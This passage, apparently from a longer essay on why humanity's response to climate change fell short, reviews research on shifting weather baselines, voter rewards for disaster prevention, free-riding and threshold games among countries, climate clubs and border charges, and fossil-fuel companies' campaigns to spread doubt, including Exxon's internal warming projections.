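Other writers have reached similar conclusions without proposing a solution. The novelist Jonathan Franzen wrote in 2019 that he could run ten thousand scenarios through his head and not find one that kept warming below 2°C, because he did not expect human nature to change. The philosopher Dale Jamieson thinks evolution poses the hardest challenge, because human brains respond strongly to sudden movements of medium-sized objects but not to a colourless gas that builds up over a century.

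*Climate Pessimism and Human Nature* (2022) places this diagnosis in the history of ideas. Franzen portrays people as separate individuals who look after themselves, a view that the article links to modern capitalism and a long Western tradition of doubt about progress. That view leaves out altruism and sociability, which are just as much part of human nature. The article also points out that pessimists could reach the same forecast without this claim about human nature, by citing weak political institutions or the power of the fossil-fuel industry.

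An idea can have a suspect history and still be true, so this critique does not refute Franzen or Jamieson. Differences between countries are a greater problem for them. Over the past decade some countries lowered their emissions while most raised theirs, and human nature is presumably the same in both groups. A trait everyone shares may explain why cutting emissions is hard everywhere, but it cannot explain why some countries did more than others.

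To find out how much of the difficulty comes from psychology, researchers have to study particular weaknesses one at a time. They have looked closely at how people notice gradual change and how they vote on precautions.

### How quickly strange weather becomes normal

People judge whether something is unusual by comparing it with what they are used to. If that standard moves as the climate changes, each year may seem fairly normal even when the total change is enormous. Researchers call this a shifting baseline.

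*Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (Moore, Obradovich and colleagues, 2019) measured how quickly people's sense of normal weather shifts. The researchers collected 2.18 billion Twitter posts sent from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016, and counted how many in each county and week were about the weather. They compared these counts with how far the temperature had departed from its 1981–1990 average for that place and time of year. Because some counties had already had several years of similar departures and others had not, the researchers could test whether people stop remarking on weather they have experienced before.

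People quickly get used to unusual weather. Unusual cold in the coldest weeks of the year at first prompted extra social media posts, but the effect disappeared after more than five consecutive years of such cold. Interest in unusual heat faded even faster, though that estimate is less precise. People seemed to base their sense of normal weather on the weather of two to eight years earlier, with the most recent part of that period counting most.

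To test whether people had stopped commenting because the weather no longer bothered them, Moore and colleagues scored the mood of posts that did not mention the weather. Extreme temperatures still made people gloomier after five to ten years of exposure.

When people's sense of normal weather shifts this fast, they can hardly notice a slow trend. Suppose a place warms by 0.3°C a decade and its residents compare today's weather with that of about five years ago. The warming they could notice is 0.15°C, far less than the usual difference from one year to the next. Moore and colleagues applied their estimated baseline to 40 simulations of this century with very high emissions. The United States grew much hotter in all of them, yet Americans would have found a given year cooler than they expected about a quarter of the time.

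However, Twitter users are not typical Americans, and people can believe in a danger without remarking on it. The study is good evidence that daily experience will not alert people to warming, but someone who has stopped noticing warm winters may still read about warming in the news and vote accordingly.

How information is presented also matters. Princeton, New Jersey, has been spared the most dramatic effects of climate change, but Lake Carnegie, where residents used to skate, had stopped freezing over. A student's research into that loss led to the experiments in *Informing the Boiling Frog*, which showed people the climate history of a fictional town. Some saw a graph of winter temperatures, and others saw a chart of whether the town's lake had frozen each winter. The trends in both were equally strong.

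The people who saw the lake chart thought climate change had affected the town more. *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025) reports a difference of 0.40 standard deviations among 799 participants (95 per cent confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54). If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who saw the lake chart would give the higher rating about 61 per cent of the time. The lake group also thought the temperature had risen more, although their chart showed no temperatures. In follow-up experiments with 398 people, those who saw yes-or-no data were more likely to perceive a sudden shift and agreed more closely on when it happened.

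Yes-or-no data thus give a gradual change something like the turning point it lacks. The effect is moderate, and nobody has yet shown that it leads people to act on climate change. But it suggests that people overlook slow threats partly because of how experts present them, which is much easier to change than how the brain works.

### What voters reward

Even voters who understand a danger may not thank a politician for preventing it. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) tested this with American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. For each county, it compared changes in the vote for the president's party with federal spending there on disaster relief and on preparedness, such as flood defences.

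Raising disaster relief from $1 to $10 per person in a county increased the vote share of the president's party there by about 0.77 of a percentage point, and an estimated $27,000 or so of relief bought one extra vote. Spending on disaster preparedness won no votes, even though each dollar prevented about $15 of future damage. Presidents therefore had little reason to fund it, and between 1985 and 2004 the government spent nearly sixteen times as much on relief as on preparedness.

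Healy and Malhotra's tests suggest that short-sightedness does not fully explain why voters fail to reward spending on preparedness, although the title of their article encourages that reading. If voters had short memories, spending in the year before an election should have counted for more than earlier spending, and it did not. That test is not decisive, because the benefits of a flood wall come later whenever the government builds it. The comparison between types of relief is stronger evidence. Money paid directly to individuals won votes, but relief that went to the community, such as debris clearing, did not. People benefited from both equally soon, so delay cannot be the whole explanation. Voters seem to reward money that reaches them personally, and preparedness mostly takes the form of public works.

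Voters may also not know about the flood wall. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, argue that Healy and Malhotra measured what politicians gained from prevention but never asked people whether they wanted it. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 Americans, 69 per cent said the government should put prevention first, and 20 per cent said relief. Most Republicans and most people with little trust in government also chose prevention. The results were similar two years later, when Covid-19 was less on people's minds.

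Gilens and colleagues then told survey respondents about a governor who was running for re-election and had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for either disaster prevention or relief. Spending on prevention improved the governor's chances 3.3 times as much as spending on relief. Since it is easy to be generous in a survey, they also looked at real votes. Between 1990 and 2022, American state legislatures called 11 referendums specifically on disaster prevention. Voters approved 82 per cent of them, compared with 75 per cent of all referendums called by state legislatures.

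The two studies are compatible because everyone in the survey learned what the governor had spent. Real voters see relief trucks on television, but few hear about a flood that was prevented. Politicians may make this worse by misjudging the public. Gilens and colleagues cite research finding that state legislators wrongly believed their constituents cared more about relief than prevention. A legislator who believes that has little reason to advertise a flood wall, so voters may not hear of it.

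Gilens and colleagues think the belief that the public resists prevention comes partly from climate policy, which they consider a special case. Climate policy is among the most polarised issues in politics, and people who oppose it would not necessarily oppose other precautions. Opposition can be strong when the personal costs are obvious. Voters in Washington State rejected a carbon price in 2016 and again in 2018. The legislature introduced one anyway, and in 2024 voters chose by a large margin to keep it. People may resist a new cost more strongly than one they already pay. If so, a government that can survive the first few years has less to fear from voters than it thinks.

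The American evidence is more encouraging for survival planning than the climate record is. A vaccine stockpile, like a flood wall and unlike a carbon price, doesn't require people to change how they heat their homes or get to work. Gilens and colleagues found that even in the groups most sceptical of government, a majority said the government should have spent more on preparing for a pandemic before Covid-19.

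### Do disasters teach governments?

One might hope that governments act once a threat has done visible harm. If they do, slow threats are a special case, and a sudden catastrophe that humanity survived would prompt the precautions that warnings had not.

Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, compared natural disasters in 85 countries over eight years with changes in each country's policies for reducing disaster risk. They measured the number of disasters and the resulting deaths, economic losses and people affected. Countries that suffered more or worse disasters did not generally improve their policies more than the others, even after the researchers allowed for national income, the type of disaster and how good the policies were at the start.

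Some countries surely did learn from particular disasters, and eight years may be too short for major reforms. But the result fits research on American voters, which has found that people who have lived through disasters are no keener on preparedness than people who have not.

Governments often fail to prepare for the next flood or earthquake, even though these disasters are sudden, local and impossible to miss. The slowness of climate change and its lack of visible harm therefore explain less of the failure to act on it than they first seem to. Nor can anybody count on a smaller catastrophe to frighten humanity into preparing for a larger one.

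### What people say they would pay

Polling can test the claim that voters will not make sacrifices for the climate. In *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action* (2024), Andre, Boneva and colleagues surveyed nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries. They found that 69 per cent said they would give 1 per cent of their income every month to fight global warming, and 89 per cent wanted their government to do more.

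The researchers also asked people to guess how many of their compatriots would give the 1 per cent. The average guess was 43 per cent, which is 26 percentage points too low. Most people were willing to give but believed they were in a minority. The mistake matters because people were more willing to contribute when they thought others would too. Some of Savulescu and Persson's herdsmen seem to be holding back because they underestimate their neighbours' willingness to contribute.

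Saying yes to a survey costs nothing, and few of these people have ever had to pay. One per cent of income is also modest, and some climate policies would cost particular households far more. Even so, real support could be well below 69 per cent and still be above half, while Savulescu and Persson's use of the jury theorem requires it to be below half. The survey is a serious problem for their claim that democracies will fail because voters are selfish, but less of a problem for their other suggestion, that business interests may keep good policies from reaching voters.

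Correcting people's guesses would take only a poll and some publicity. It is unclear how much this would affect governments, because a country may hold back out of doubts about other countries, whatever its citizens think of one another.

### When a vote protects later players

People who are not yet born cannot vote, answer surveys or return a favour. *Cooperating with the future* (Hauser, Rand and colleagues, 2014) studied how people treat them, using a game played by one group after another. Each group of five shares a pool of 100 units, and each player may take up to 20. The pool refills for the next group if the players take no more than 50 in total; otherwise, later groups get nothing. Players earn real money from the game and gain nothing by leaving units for strangers.

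When each player decided alone how much to take, the groups almost always destroyed the resource. Most players took a sustainable share, but a greedy minority took enough to ruin it. The researchers then let the players vote. Each player proposed an amount, and everyone received the median of the five proposals. Under this rule, the groups consistently preserved the resource.

Voting can protect the resource without making players more generous. Suppose five players are drawn at random from a population in which two-thirds are content with 10 units each and the rest want 20. Without a vote, a single player who takes 20 pushes the total over 50, so the resource survives only if all five are content with 10, which happens about 13 per cent of the time. With a vote, it survives if at least three are content with 10, which happens about 79 per cent of the time. Hauser and colleagues found that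 voting also reassured people who were willing to hold back only if others did.

This is the jury theorem working in democracy's favour, without moral enhancement. It does require a majority that cares somewhat about later generations. The players had one, and the survey in 125 countries suggests that many electorates do too. But the game had no lobbyists or political parties, nobody disputed how fast the pool would refill, and the sums were small. It shows that, under good rules, ordinary people can protect strangers who come after them, but it doesn't show how often real politics provides such rules.

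### Fixed limits and changeable rules

People will probably keep forgetting what the weather was like thirty years ago and caring more about their own children than about strangers in 2150. These limits seem fixed or nearly fixed, and they would hamper the response to any danger that people had to notice and care about on their own. But their strength varies with the situation. Gilens and colleagues cite a study in which people neglected the uncertain future much less when judging environmental policy than when managing their own money.

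Institutions can detect much of the slow change that people overlook. Climate scientists measure warming against the 1850–1900 average, so the measured warming of 1.37°C doesn't shrink as people get used to the heat. People can also change the arrangements that affect whether voters hear about a precaution and whether politicians know what voters want. One such proposal is to create special bodies to speak for future generations.

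Short-sightedness therefore only partly supports the survival argument, whose second premise is that whatever weakened the climate response would also weaken the response to other dangers. People are poor at sensing slow change and don't reward precautions they never hear about, and both failings would carry over to other dangers. For dangers nobody has yet experienced, such as an engineered pandemic, the public also has no memories to go by. But the evidence does not support the stronger claim that people refuse to pay for the future.

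Hauser and colleagues found that voting saved the resource only when the result bound every player. When it bound only some of them, the others could still take as much as they liked. No vote binds every country in the world, although a parliament can bind everyone within its own borders.

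## Does each country hold back because others might not act?

Because no vote binds them all, governments decide for themselves how far to cut emissions, and each is tempted to free-ride on the others' cuts. William Nordhaus, an economist who won a Nobel prize for his work on climate change, thinks free-riding is the main reason for the weak response. In The New York Review of Books, he accepted that other causes, such as a poorly informed public and the oil and coal lobbies, play a part, but he thought free-riding more fundamental than any of them.

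If Nordhaus is right, the same problem should appear wherever countries have to pay for a global public good, not only in climate change.

### A game with ten countries

In a simple model with ten identical countries, each can pay 1 for a cut in emissions that brings every country, including the one that pays, a benefit of 0.3. The world therefore gains 3 for every 1 spent. If all ten pay, each receives 3 and nets 2.

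If one country stops paying, the other nine countries' cuts still bring it 2.7 and it spends nothing, so it is 0.7 better off than before. The same is true for each of the other nine. Whatever the rest do, a country that pays 1 gets back only 0.3 of it, so none pays and they all end up with nothing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

A country would hold back even if it were guaranteed that the other nine would pay, because it could then receive the full 2.7 without paying anything itself.

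A catastrophe can change that. Suppose all ten countries know that each will lose 5 unless they all pay. The table shows what one country ends up with in each version of the game.

| What the country does | The nine others pay | None of the others pays |
|---|---|---|
| Pays (no catastrophe in the game) | 2 | −0.7 |
| Does not pay (no catastrophe in the game) | 2.7 | 0 |
| Pays (catastrophe unless all ten pay) | 2 | −5.7 |
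| Does not pay (catastrophe unless all ten pay) | −2.3 | −5 |

With the catastrophe included, a country does best to pay if the others pay and to keep its money if they don't, so this is a coordination game. Once everyone is paying, no country wants to stop, because it would bring the disaster on itself. But a country that doubts the others now has a good reason to hold back. If it expects the other nine to decide independently, it should pay only if it thinks each of them is at least 80 per cent likely to pay. A treaty can do a great deal of good here simply by reassuring each country that the others will pay.

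The reassurance works only if countries know where the threshold is. Suppose instead that the number of payers needed to prevent the catastrophe is equally likely to be anything from one to ten. Each payment then lowers the chance of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, which is worth 0.5 to the country that pays, because the catastrophe would cost it 5. With the ordinary benefit of 0.3, the country gets back 0.8 for every 1 it spends. The game is a prisoner's dilemma again, so no country has an incentive to pay, even though all ten could prevent the catastrophe by paying.

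### What people did with real money

In 2008 Manfred Milinski, an evolutionary biologist, and his colleagues had students play a version of the threshold game. Each of the six players in a group started with €40 and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account in each of ten rounds. If the account reached €120, everyone kept what they had left, which was €20 for a player who had given a fair share. If the account fell short, they risked losing all their remaining money. The risk was 90 per cent for ten groups, 50 per cent for another ten and 10 per cent for the last ten.

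Five of the ten groups facing a 90 per cent risk reached the target, compared with one at 50 per cent and none at 10 per cent. The failures at 10 per cent were sensible, since a player who gave nothing would keep €36 on average. At 90 per cent, a player who gave nothing would keep only €4 on average if the group failed. Half the groups failed anyway, so a known threshold and a grave risk do not guarantee cooperation, even though they make it reasonable.

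Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested what happens when nobody knows the threshold, meaning how much a group must contribute to avoid a loss. Each group had ten players with 20 chips each, and every chip contributed paid 5 cents to each player. Half of a player's chips cost 10 cents each to contribute, and the other half cost €1 each. In the basic version, each player lost €15 unless the group contributed 150 chips. In a second version the loss could be between €10 and €20, and in a third the threshold could be between 100 and 200 chips.

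Groups that knew the threshold usually cooperated, even when they did not know how large the loss would be. When the threshold was uncertain, cooperation collapsed. The arithmetic resembles that of the ten countries. Within the uncertain range, contributing one more chip lowered the chance of disaster by 1 percentage point, which saved the contributor 15 cents on average. The 5-cent payment brought the total benefit to 20 cents, far less than the €1 that each of the more expensive chips cost.

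Before contributing, the players could propose a group target and pledge an amount, as governments do at climate conferences. That may be why groups with a known threshold did better than Milinski's, which could not communicate in this way. Groups with an uncertain threshold still failed, although they could also make proposals and pledges. Barrett and Dannenberg think their result explains why countries agree on a goal meant to prevent catastrophe and then act as if unaware of the risk. Climate scientists expect tipping points but cannot say exactly where they lie, and diplomats set the limits of 1.5°C and 2°C.

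### What the games leave out

The students had a few euros at stake and answered to nobody. A government's voters, ministries and industries want different things, and its actions depend partly on which of them wins. Countries also differ greatly in size and wealth, and some would gain from a little warming or lose heavily if the world stopped using oil.

Yang and Sandberg (2023), in *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks*, criticize this kind of game theory more broadly. It usually models a few players, or a few types of player, under fixed and explicit rules, whereas large human groups contain many kinds of actor, who change how they interact over time. Yang and Sandberg also think that researchers who focus on how cooperation fails can neglect how groups achieve more than their members could alone.

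The costs in the games also stay fixed. In *Catalytic cooperation*, Hale (2020) argues that the first countries to act can gradually change what the rest gain or lose by acting. In the ten-country game, suppose each country that pays makes the next cut 0.1 cheaper, as early buyers of solar panels did. After eight countries have paid, a cut costs 0.2 and brings its buyer 0.3, so the last two pay out of self-interest. The first countries still have to act at a loss, but a few generous or far-sighted ones could start the process without a worldwide agreement.

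### Treaties that cannot punish

No court or police force can make a state honour a climate treaty. The Kyoto Protocol required a country that missed its target to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus a penalty of 30 per cent. But a country could avoid this by leaving the treaty, as Canada did in 2011, or by refusing a target for the next period.

Members also cannot easily use emissions to punish a country that cheats. If they respond by burning more coal, they harm everyone, including themselves. In a trade dispute, by contrast, they could put a tariff on the offender alone.

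Canada's exit is a common example of free-riding, but it fits the simple game poorly. In Marketplace's *Could 'free riders' derail climate talks?* (2015), Eileen Claussen, a former American climate official, said that the half-hearted participation of the United States and China had given countries like Canada some impetus to say they weren't doing it either. Scott Barrett, the economist who ran the threshold experiment with Dannenberg, told the programme that free riders have "a corrosive effect on cooperation by the cooperators". In the plain ten-country game, a country gets the same return on its own payment whether or not others pay, so their refusal gives it no reason to stop. Canada looks more like a player in the coordination game who has lost faith in the others, or a government worried that its industries will lose business to foreign rivals.

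Without penalties, a treaty in the plain game can keep only four members. Each pays 1 and receives 1.2, for a net gain of 0.2. If one left, the other three would each be paying 1 to receive 0.9, so they would stop too, and the country that left would lose its 0.2. Each member therefore stays. A fifth member would net 0.5, but it would get 1.2 by dropping out while the other four kept paying, so it would drop out. The four-member treaty gives the world a total gain of 8, out of a possible 20.

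*Testing the free-rider hypothesis in climate policy* (Schmidt, Drupp and colleagues, 2022) develops a similar model in which countries differ in population and deeper cuts cost progressively more. In that model, at most two countries join an agreement, and one of them is always the largest. Nearly every state has joined the real climate treaties, which the theory can explain only by how little those treaties demand. Nordhaus's *Foreign Affairs* article *How to Fix Failing Global Climate Accords* (2020) argues that the voluntary arrangements behind Kyoto and Paris invite free-riding and so undermine any agreement.

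### A veto for every state

Governments have also never agreed on a voting rule under the UN climate convention. The draft rules of procedure contain one, but some states, including Saudi Arabia, opposed it in the 1990s, and the conference has worked by consensus ever since. In practice, a decision passes unless a state objects strongly enough to stop it. Chairs have occasionally overruled an objection, as the Mexican chair did with Bolivia's in Cancún in 2010, but they cannot do that to a large state or a determined group.

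Consensus is a demanding rule. If 190 states each had an independent 99 per cent chance of accepting a text, all would accept it only about 15 per cent of the time. Negotiators therefore cut a text down to what the least willing states will accept. States cannot easily change the rule, because that would also require consensus. Chatterjee and Kung list decision-making in the UN climate process among the items left unresolved at COP31.

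A state that uses its veto is not necessarily free-riding. A free rider wants other countries to cut emissions as much as possible, but a country that depends on oil sales may want them not to cut at all, even if someone else paid the entire bill. Penalties for members that do nothing would not remove that objection. The veto only blocks joint decisions, so any group of willing countries can still act together outside the conference.

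### Nordhaus's climate club

*Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) proposes a club of willing countries. Members would agree on a target price for carbon dioxide and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. In Nordhaus's model, coalitions without sanctions are stable only if they cut emissions very little, but small trade penalties can hold together a large coalition that cuts emissions a lot.

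The ten-country game shows why. A country loses 0.7 by paying, so joining is worthwhile if the penalty for staying out is larger than that. If each member's tariff costs an outsider 0.1, a country facing eight members loses 0.8 by staying out and therefore joins, while one facing three members loses only 0.3 and stays out. The club is therefore hard to start, which is why a large market matters much more than a long list of signatories. Tariffs also cost the countries that impose them, and outsiders may retaliate.

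The European Union has come closest to building such a penalty. Since January 2026 its Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism has charged importers for the carbon emitted in making the steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity they bring in. The charge follows the price of permits in Europe's emissions market, and importers may deduct any carbon price the producer has already paid at home. This gives foreign governments a reason to introduce a carbon price, since they can then collect money from their own factories that would otherwise go to Europe.

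Europe's border charge gives other governments a much weaker reason to act than the club tariff Nordhaus had in mind. A country that sells Europe coffee and shirts loses nothing, however much it pollutes, while a clean steelworks pays little even if its government has no climate policy. The charge also won't apply in full until 2034, because Europe is phasing it in as its own factories lose their free permits. According to Schmidt and colleagues, a border charge addresses the worry of a government that would act but fears for its industries, while a club tariff addresses governments that would rather let others cut emissions. The European charge may let Europe cut its own emissions without driving steelmaking abroad, yet lead few other governments to cut theirs.

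Voters might accept tougher measures. In *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change*, Tingley and Tomz (2013) surveyed people in the United States and 25 other countries and found little enthusiasm for cutting emissions only if other countries do the same. The public did support economic sanctions against polluters. But Chatterjee and Kung report that many developing countries objected at COP31 to the harm from one-sided trade measures such as the European charge. Europe needs these countries' consent for every decision the conference makes.

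### The fight at home

In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, Aklin and Mildenberger (2020) argue that the theory of free-riding misdescribes climate politics. They searched quantitative data, archives and interviews with officials for signs that governments hold back in order to free-ride, and found the evidence weak for such an influential theory. The record fitted neither of the two predictions they drew from the theory, that governments would adjust their policies to match what others do and that they would do very little without a treaty to restrain free riders.

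In their view, governments mostly respond to domestic conflict over climate policy, which takes money from some people and gives it to others. A country's policy depends on who wins that conflict. Suppose that closing old coal plants would bring the country's other inhabitants benefits, mostly cleaner air, worth 1.5 times what it would cost the plants' owners. The country would gain even if no other country acted, so free-riding cannot be the obstacle. But if the owners have more influence over the government than the people downwind, the plants stay open.

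People close to the negotiations seem inclined to agree. Schmidt and colleagues cite a survey in which experts from the UN climate convention and the IPCC, on the whole, rated opposition from special interests as the most important obstacle. They rated free-riding as very or extremely important less often than most of the other obstacles.

Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment*, replied that standard models of collective action make neither of the two predictions, so the evidence in the original article cannot count against those models. Suppose a tonne of carbon dioxide does $200 of harm worldwide, and a tenth of that harm falls on one large country. That country saves itself $20 with every tonne it cuts, so a selfish government would make all the cuts that cost less than $20 a tonne, with or without a treaty. A free-rider in this sense does too little, but may still do quite a lot.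 The selfish government also doesn't match others' efforts. If their cuts make its own less urgent, it does less when they do more.

Aklin and Mildenberger defended their position in a reply, *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics* (2023). Both sides have a point. Kennard and Schnakenberg show that the original tests could not have refuted the theory, but this also means that surviving those tests does not support it. Support would have to come from testing a prediction that could turn out to be false.

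### Two predictions that could fail

The best test would be to observe a government that suddenly became surer of what other countries would do, while nothing changed at home. A free rider would do less once it expected more from the others, or would carry on as before. A government that was only waiting for reassurance would do more. If domestic political conflict alone decides climate policy, greater certainty about other countries should make hardly any difference.

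American presidential elections are a fairly good test of this, because other countries do not choose the winner and the result changes what they can expect from a very large emitter. *Learning and Free-Riding in International Climate Policymaking* (Melnick, 2025) compared how many climate laws other countries passed before and after the elections of 2016 and 2020. After Joe Biden's victory, the chance that a country passed a climate law in a given month rose by about 7 percentage points, from a typical level of around 12 per cent. After Donald Trump's victory it fell by about 2 points, too little to distinguish from chance. If countries had been free-riding, they would have passed fewer laws after Biden's win and more after Trump's.

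Melnick found the same pattern over a longer period, in laws that about 200 countries passed between 1990 and 2024. When the rest of the world passed twice as many laws in one year, a country's chance of passing at least one the next year was about 19 percentage points higher.

Melnick presents these as correlations that test an assumption, not as proof of cause and effect. Cheaper solar panels or a deadline for new pledges could lead many countries to legislate at once. The 2020 election also took place during a pandemic, when governments were writing enormous spending bills, although the result held when Melnick tried to account for such influences. And passing a law may not cut emissions. Melnick's explanation still includes free-riding. When one country invests heavily in clean energy, others have less need to act, but they also learn that someone expects the investment to be profitable,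 and the second effect can outweigh the first.

Pledges are harder to interpret. Houser, Larsen and Greenstone calculate in *Does the World Free Ride on US Pledges to Reduce Greenhouse Gas Emissions?* that other countries have pledged between 2.5 and 10.8 tonnes of cuts for every tonne that the United States has pledged. This ratio may not reflect a response to the United States. The rest of the world emits eight or nine times as much, so equal percentage cuts would produce a ratio in that range even if no country paid attention to any other.

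Schmidt and colleagues tested a different prediction, that a country looking after only its own people should set a carbon price in proportion to its population, all else being equal. A larger population suffers more of the harm from each tonne emitted. In the example with $200 of harm, a country with a tenth of the world's people would charge $20, and one with a thousandth would charge 20 cents. A government that cared about the whole world would charge the same price whatever its country's population.

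The researchers compared population with the average carbon price in 195 countries, mostly in 2020, and counted countries without a price as zero. Countries with more people did not have higher prices. The estimated relationship was slightly negative, and chance could easily have produced it. There was also no positive relationship among the 40 countries that had a carbon price, even after the researchers allowed for factors such as income, the quality of government and dependence on fossil fuels. Sweden, which has about one in 800 of the world's people, taxes many fuels at more than $100 a tonne.

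Small samples often miss real effects, but this one should be hard to miss, because the theory implies that India's carbon price would be about a thousand times Estonia's if the two countries were otherwise alike. A more serious complication is that Estonia shares one emissions market with more than two dozen other European Union members, so for this purpose they act partly as a single country of 450 million people. A defender of the theory could say that they have solved the free-rider problem among themselves, with a parliament and courts that the rest of the world lacks. Carbon prices also don't reflect the subsidies and regulations that many large countries use as climate policy.

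Simple free-riding therefore poorly explains why some countries do more than others and why they tend to act at the same time. It could still help explain why nearly all of them do too little, because a comparison between governments would not reveal a temptation they all share. The two views are also compatible. *The new international politics of decarbonisation and climate preservation*, a British Academy paper, traces states' failure to cooperate to costs that fall mainly on fossil-fuel producers, who pass them on to consumers or lobby to prevent the policy. On that account, domestic conflict over these costs helps determine the payoffs governments face in international negotiations.

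### Which dangers have the same payoffs?

If free-riding is the main obstacle, the climate record suggests that countries will also neglect other precautions that cost one country money and protect everybody a little. Disease surveillance is an example, since a poor country that detects an outbreak early may lose its tourists and save mostly foreigners. The right tools would then be penalties, payments and clubs of countries. Appeals to conscience would achieve little, and a promise to act only if others do might backfire. Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger (2023), in *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, ran experiments in ten large emitters and found that only unconditional pledges raised support for climate action abroad.

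If domestic opposition matters more than the fear that other countries won't act, planners should ask who would lose from a precaution and how much power they have. Few people oppose a vaccine stockpile, and its suppliers will lobby for it. Limits on a profitable technology would face powerful opposition in any country where the industry is strong. Even a perfectly enforced treaty would not help much there, because the governments that would have to sign it would be under pressure from that industry.

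The threshold experiments suggest that countries may struggle to cooperate against dangers nobody has faced before. No one knows how many unsafe laboratories the world can tolerate before one of them releases an engineered disease, so countries have no known threshold to coordinate on. A large enough potential loss can still lead them to act. In the ten-country game with an uncertain threshold, a selfish country contributes if it would lose more than 7 in the catastrophe, because a tenth of that loss plus the ordinary benefit of 0.3 exceeds the 1 it gives up by contributing. A catastrophe that might kill most of a country's people would easily exceed that level of loss.

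But each of the ten countries controls a tenth of the risk. By contrast, a country that could lower the chance of disaster by only a thousandth would need to expect a loss of 700 for acting to be worthwhile. A handful of large states might therefore have good reason to guard against extinction at their own expense, unless the people at home who would pay for it stopped them.

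## How did companies and political groups delay action and spread doubt?

Fossil-fuel producers stood to lose more than almost anyone from a fast cut in emissions, and since the late 1980s many of them have worked to prevent one. Political groups that disliked regulation of any kind became their allies. Organised effort to prevent, weaken or postpone climate policy is called obstruction. Brulle and Roberts (2024), in their *Introduction* to a book on obstruction in Europe, complain that scholars have offered many theories of why climate policy failed but have barely studied obstruction as a cause.

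### How organised doubt works

In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway trace the method of spreading doubt about climate science to American cigarette makers. In 1953, as evidence mounted that smoking caused lung cancer, the companies hired a public relations firm and began paying for research and publicity that cast doubt on the link. "Doubt is our product", a tobacco executive wrote in a 1969 memo. The companies didn't have to show that cigarettes were safe, only to keep people unsure whether they were harmful.

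A few prominent physicists applied the method to other subjects. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, had overseen medical research funding for the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds. He then helped found the George C. Marshall Institute, a think tank that in 1989 began disputing the evidence for human-caused warming. Oreskes and Conway think Seitz and his colleagues acted mainly out of conviction. They had built their careers during the Cold War and saw environmental regulation as a step towards socialism.

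Fossil-fuel, energy and manufacturing companies set up the Global Climate Coalition, an American lobby group, to resist limits on emissions. In 1995 the coalition's own scientific advisers wrote in an internal draft that the scientific basis for the greenhouse effect "is well established and cannot be denied", but the coalition kept telling the public that the science was unsettled.

Companies pay other people to raise doubts about climate change, because few would trust an oil company on the subject. Newspaper readers who see an institute's name usually can't tell who funds it. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, found that ExxonMobil gave nearly $16 million to 43 advocacy organisations between 1998 and 2005. *Foundations of climate denial* (Jacques, 2025) describes a coalition of fossil-fuel corporations, conservative think tanks and foundations, and a few dissenting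 scientists.

These experts can demand complete certainty before action, which science never provides, so they rarely need to argue that warming is impossible. In 1998 a group convened by the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, planned a campaign that it would consider successful when average citizens recognised the uncertainties in climate science. If the debate looks evenly balanced, governments tend to leave things as they are, which is what the companies want.

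Journalists unintentionally helped spread doubt by quoting both sides. According to *Steering the Climate Discourse* (Aronczyk, Boykoff and colleagues, 2025), a study of major American newspapers from 1988 to 2002 found that 53 per cent of articles on climate change gave similar weight to scientists who thought people were warming the planet and to those who doubted it. If 97 in every 100 climate scientists agree that people are warming the planet, a reporter who picked two at random would get one from each side only about 6 per cent of the time. Aronczyk and colleagues say such coverage has since become less common but has not disappeared.

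Opponents of climate action also time their efforts to coincide with decisions. In 1997, as governments prepared to negotiate the Kyoto Protocol, American industry groups ran an advertising campaign against the treaty. Scientific American's *Exxon's Own Models Predicted Global Warming—It Ignored Them* recounts a speech in China by Exxon's chief executive, Lee Raymond, who said that acting then rather than twenty years later was "highly unlikely" to affect temperatures in the middle of the next century. He was addressing a country whose refusal to accept emissions limits was American senators' main reason for opposing the treaty.

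### What Exxon's scientists predicted

Exxon has left the fullest public record of what a fossil-fuel company knew. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) examined 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers by the company's scientists. Twelve of these documents and papers contained a total of 16 projections of future temperature, dating from 1977 to 2003. Exxon's scientists built or ran the models behind 12 of the projections, usually with academic colleagues, and took the other four from outside research.

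The researchers compared each projection with the warming that followed, up to 2019. They ran a second comparison that adjusted for differences between assumed and actual greenhouse gas levels, since a good climate model can give a wrong temperature if people burn more coal than expected. Between 63 and 83 per cent of the projections were consistent with the observed warming, depending on the comparison and on whether they counted variants of the same projection separately.

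Exxon's projections averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade, give or take 0.04°C. Projections by academic and government scientists from about the same period averaged 0.19°C. Supran and colleagues also calculated skill scores, which give 100 per cent to a perfect projection and zero to one no more accurate than a forecast of no warming. The company's projections averaged 67 per cent and the independent ones 69 per cent. Exxon's earliest projection, from 1977, overestimated warming so much that a forecast of no warming would have been more accurate.

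The company's public statements were very different. In 2015 Raymond's successor, Rex Tillerson, said that nobody really knew how the effects of 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would differ from those of 450, because the models were "not that good". An Exxon projection from 1982 implied a difference of 1.3°C. A 1988 company memo had set out a public strategy to "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science. Yet the company's own projections were about as uncertain as academic ones, and they excluded the possibility of no human-caused warming.

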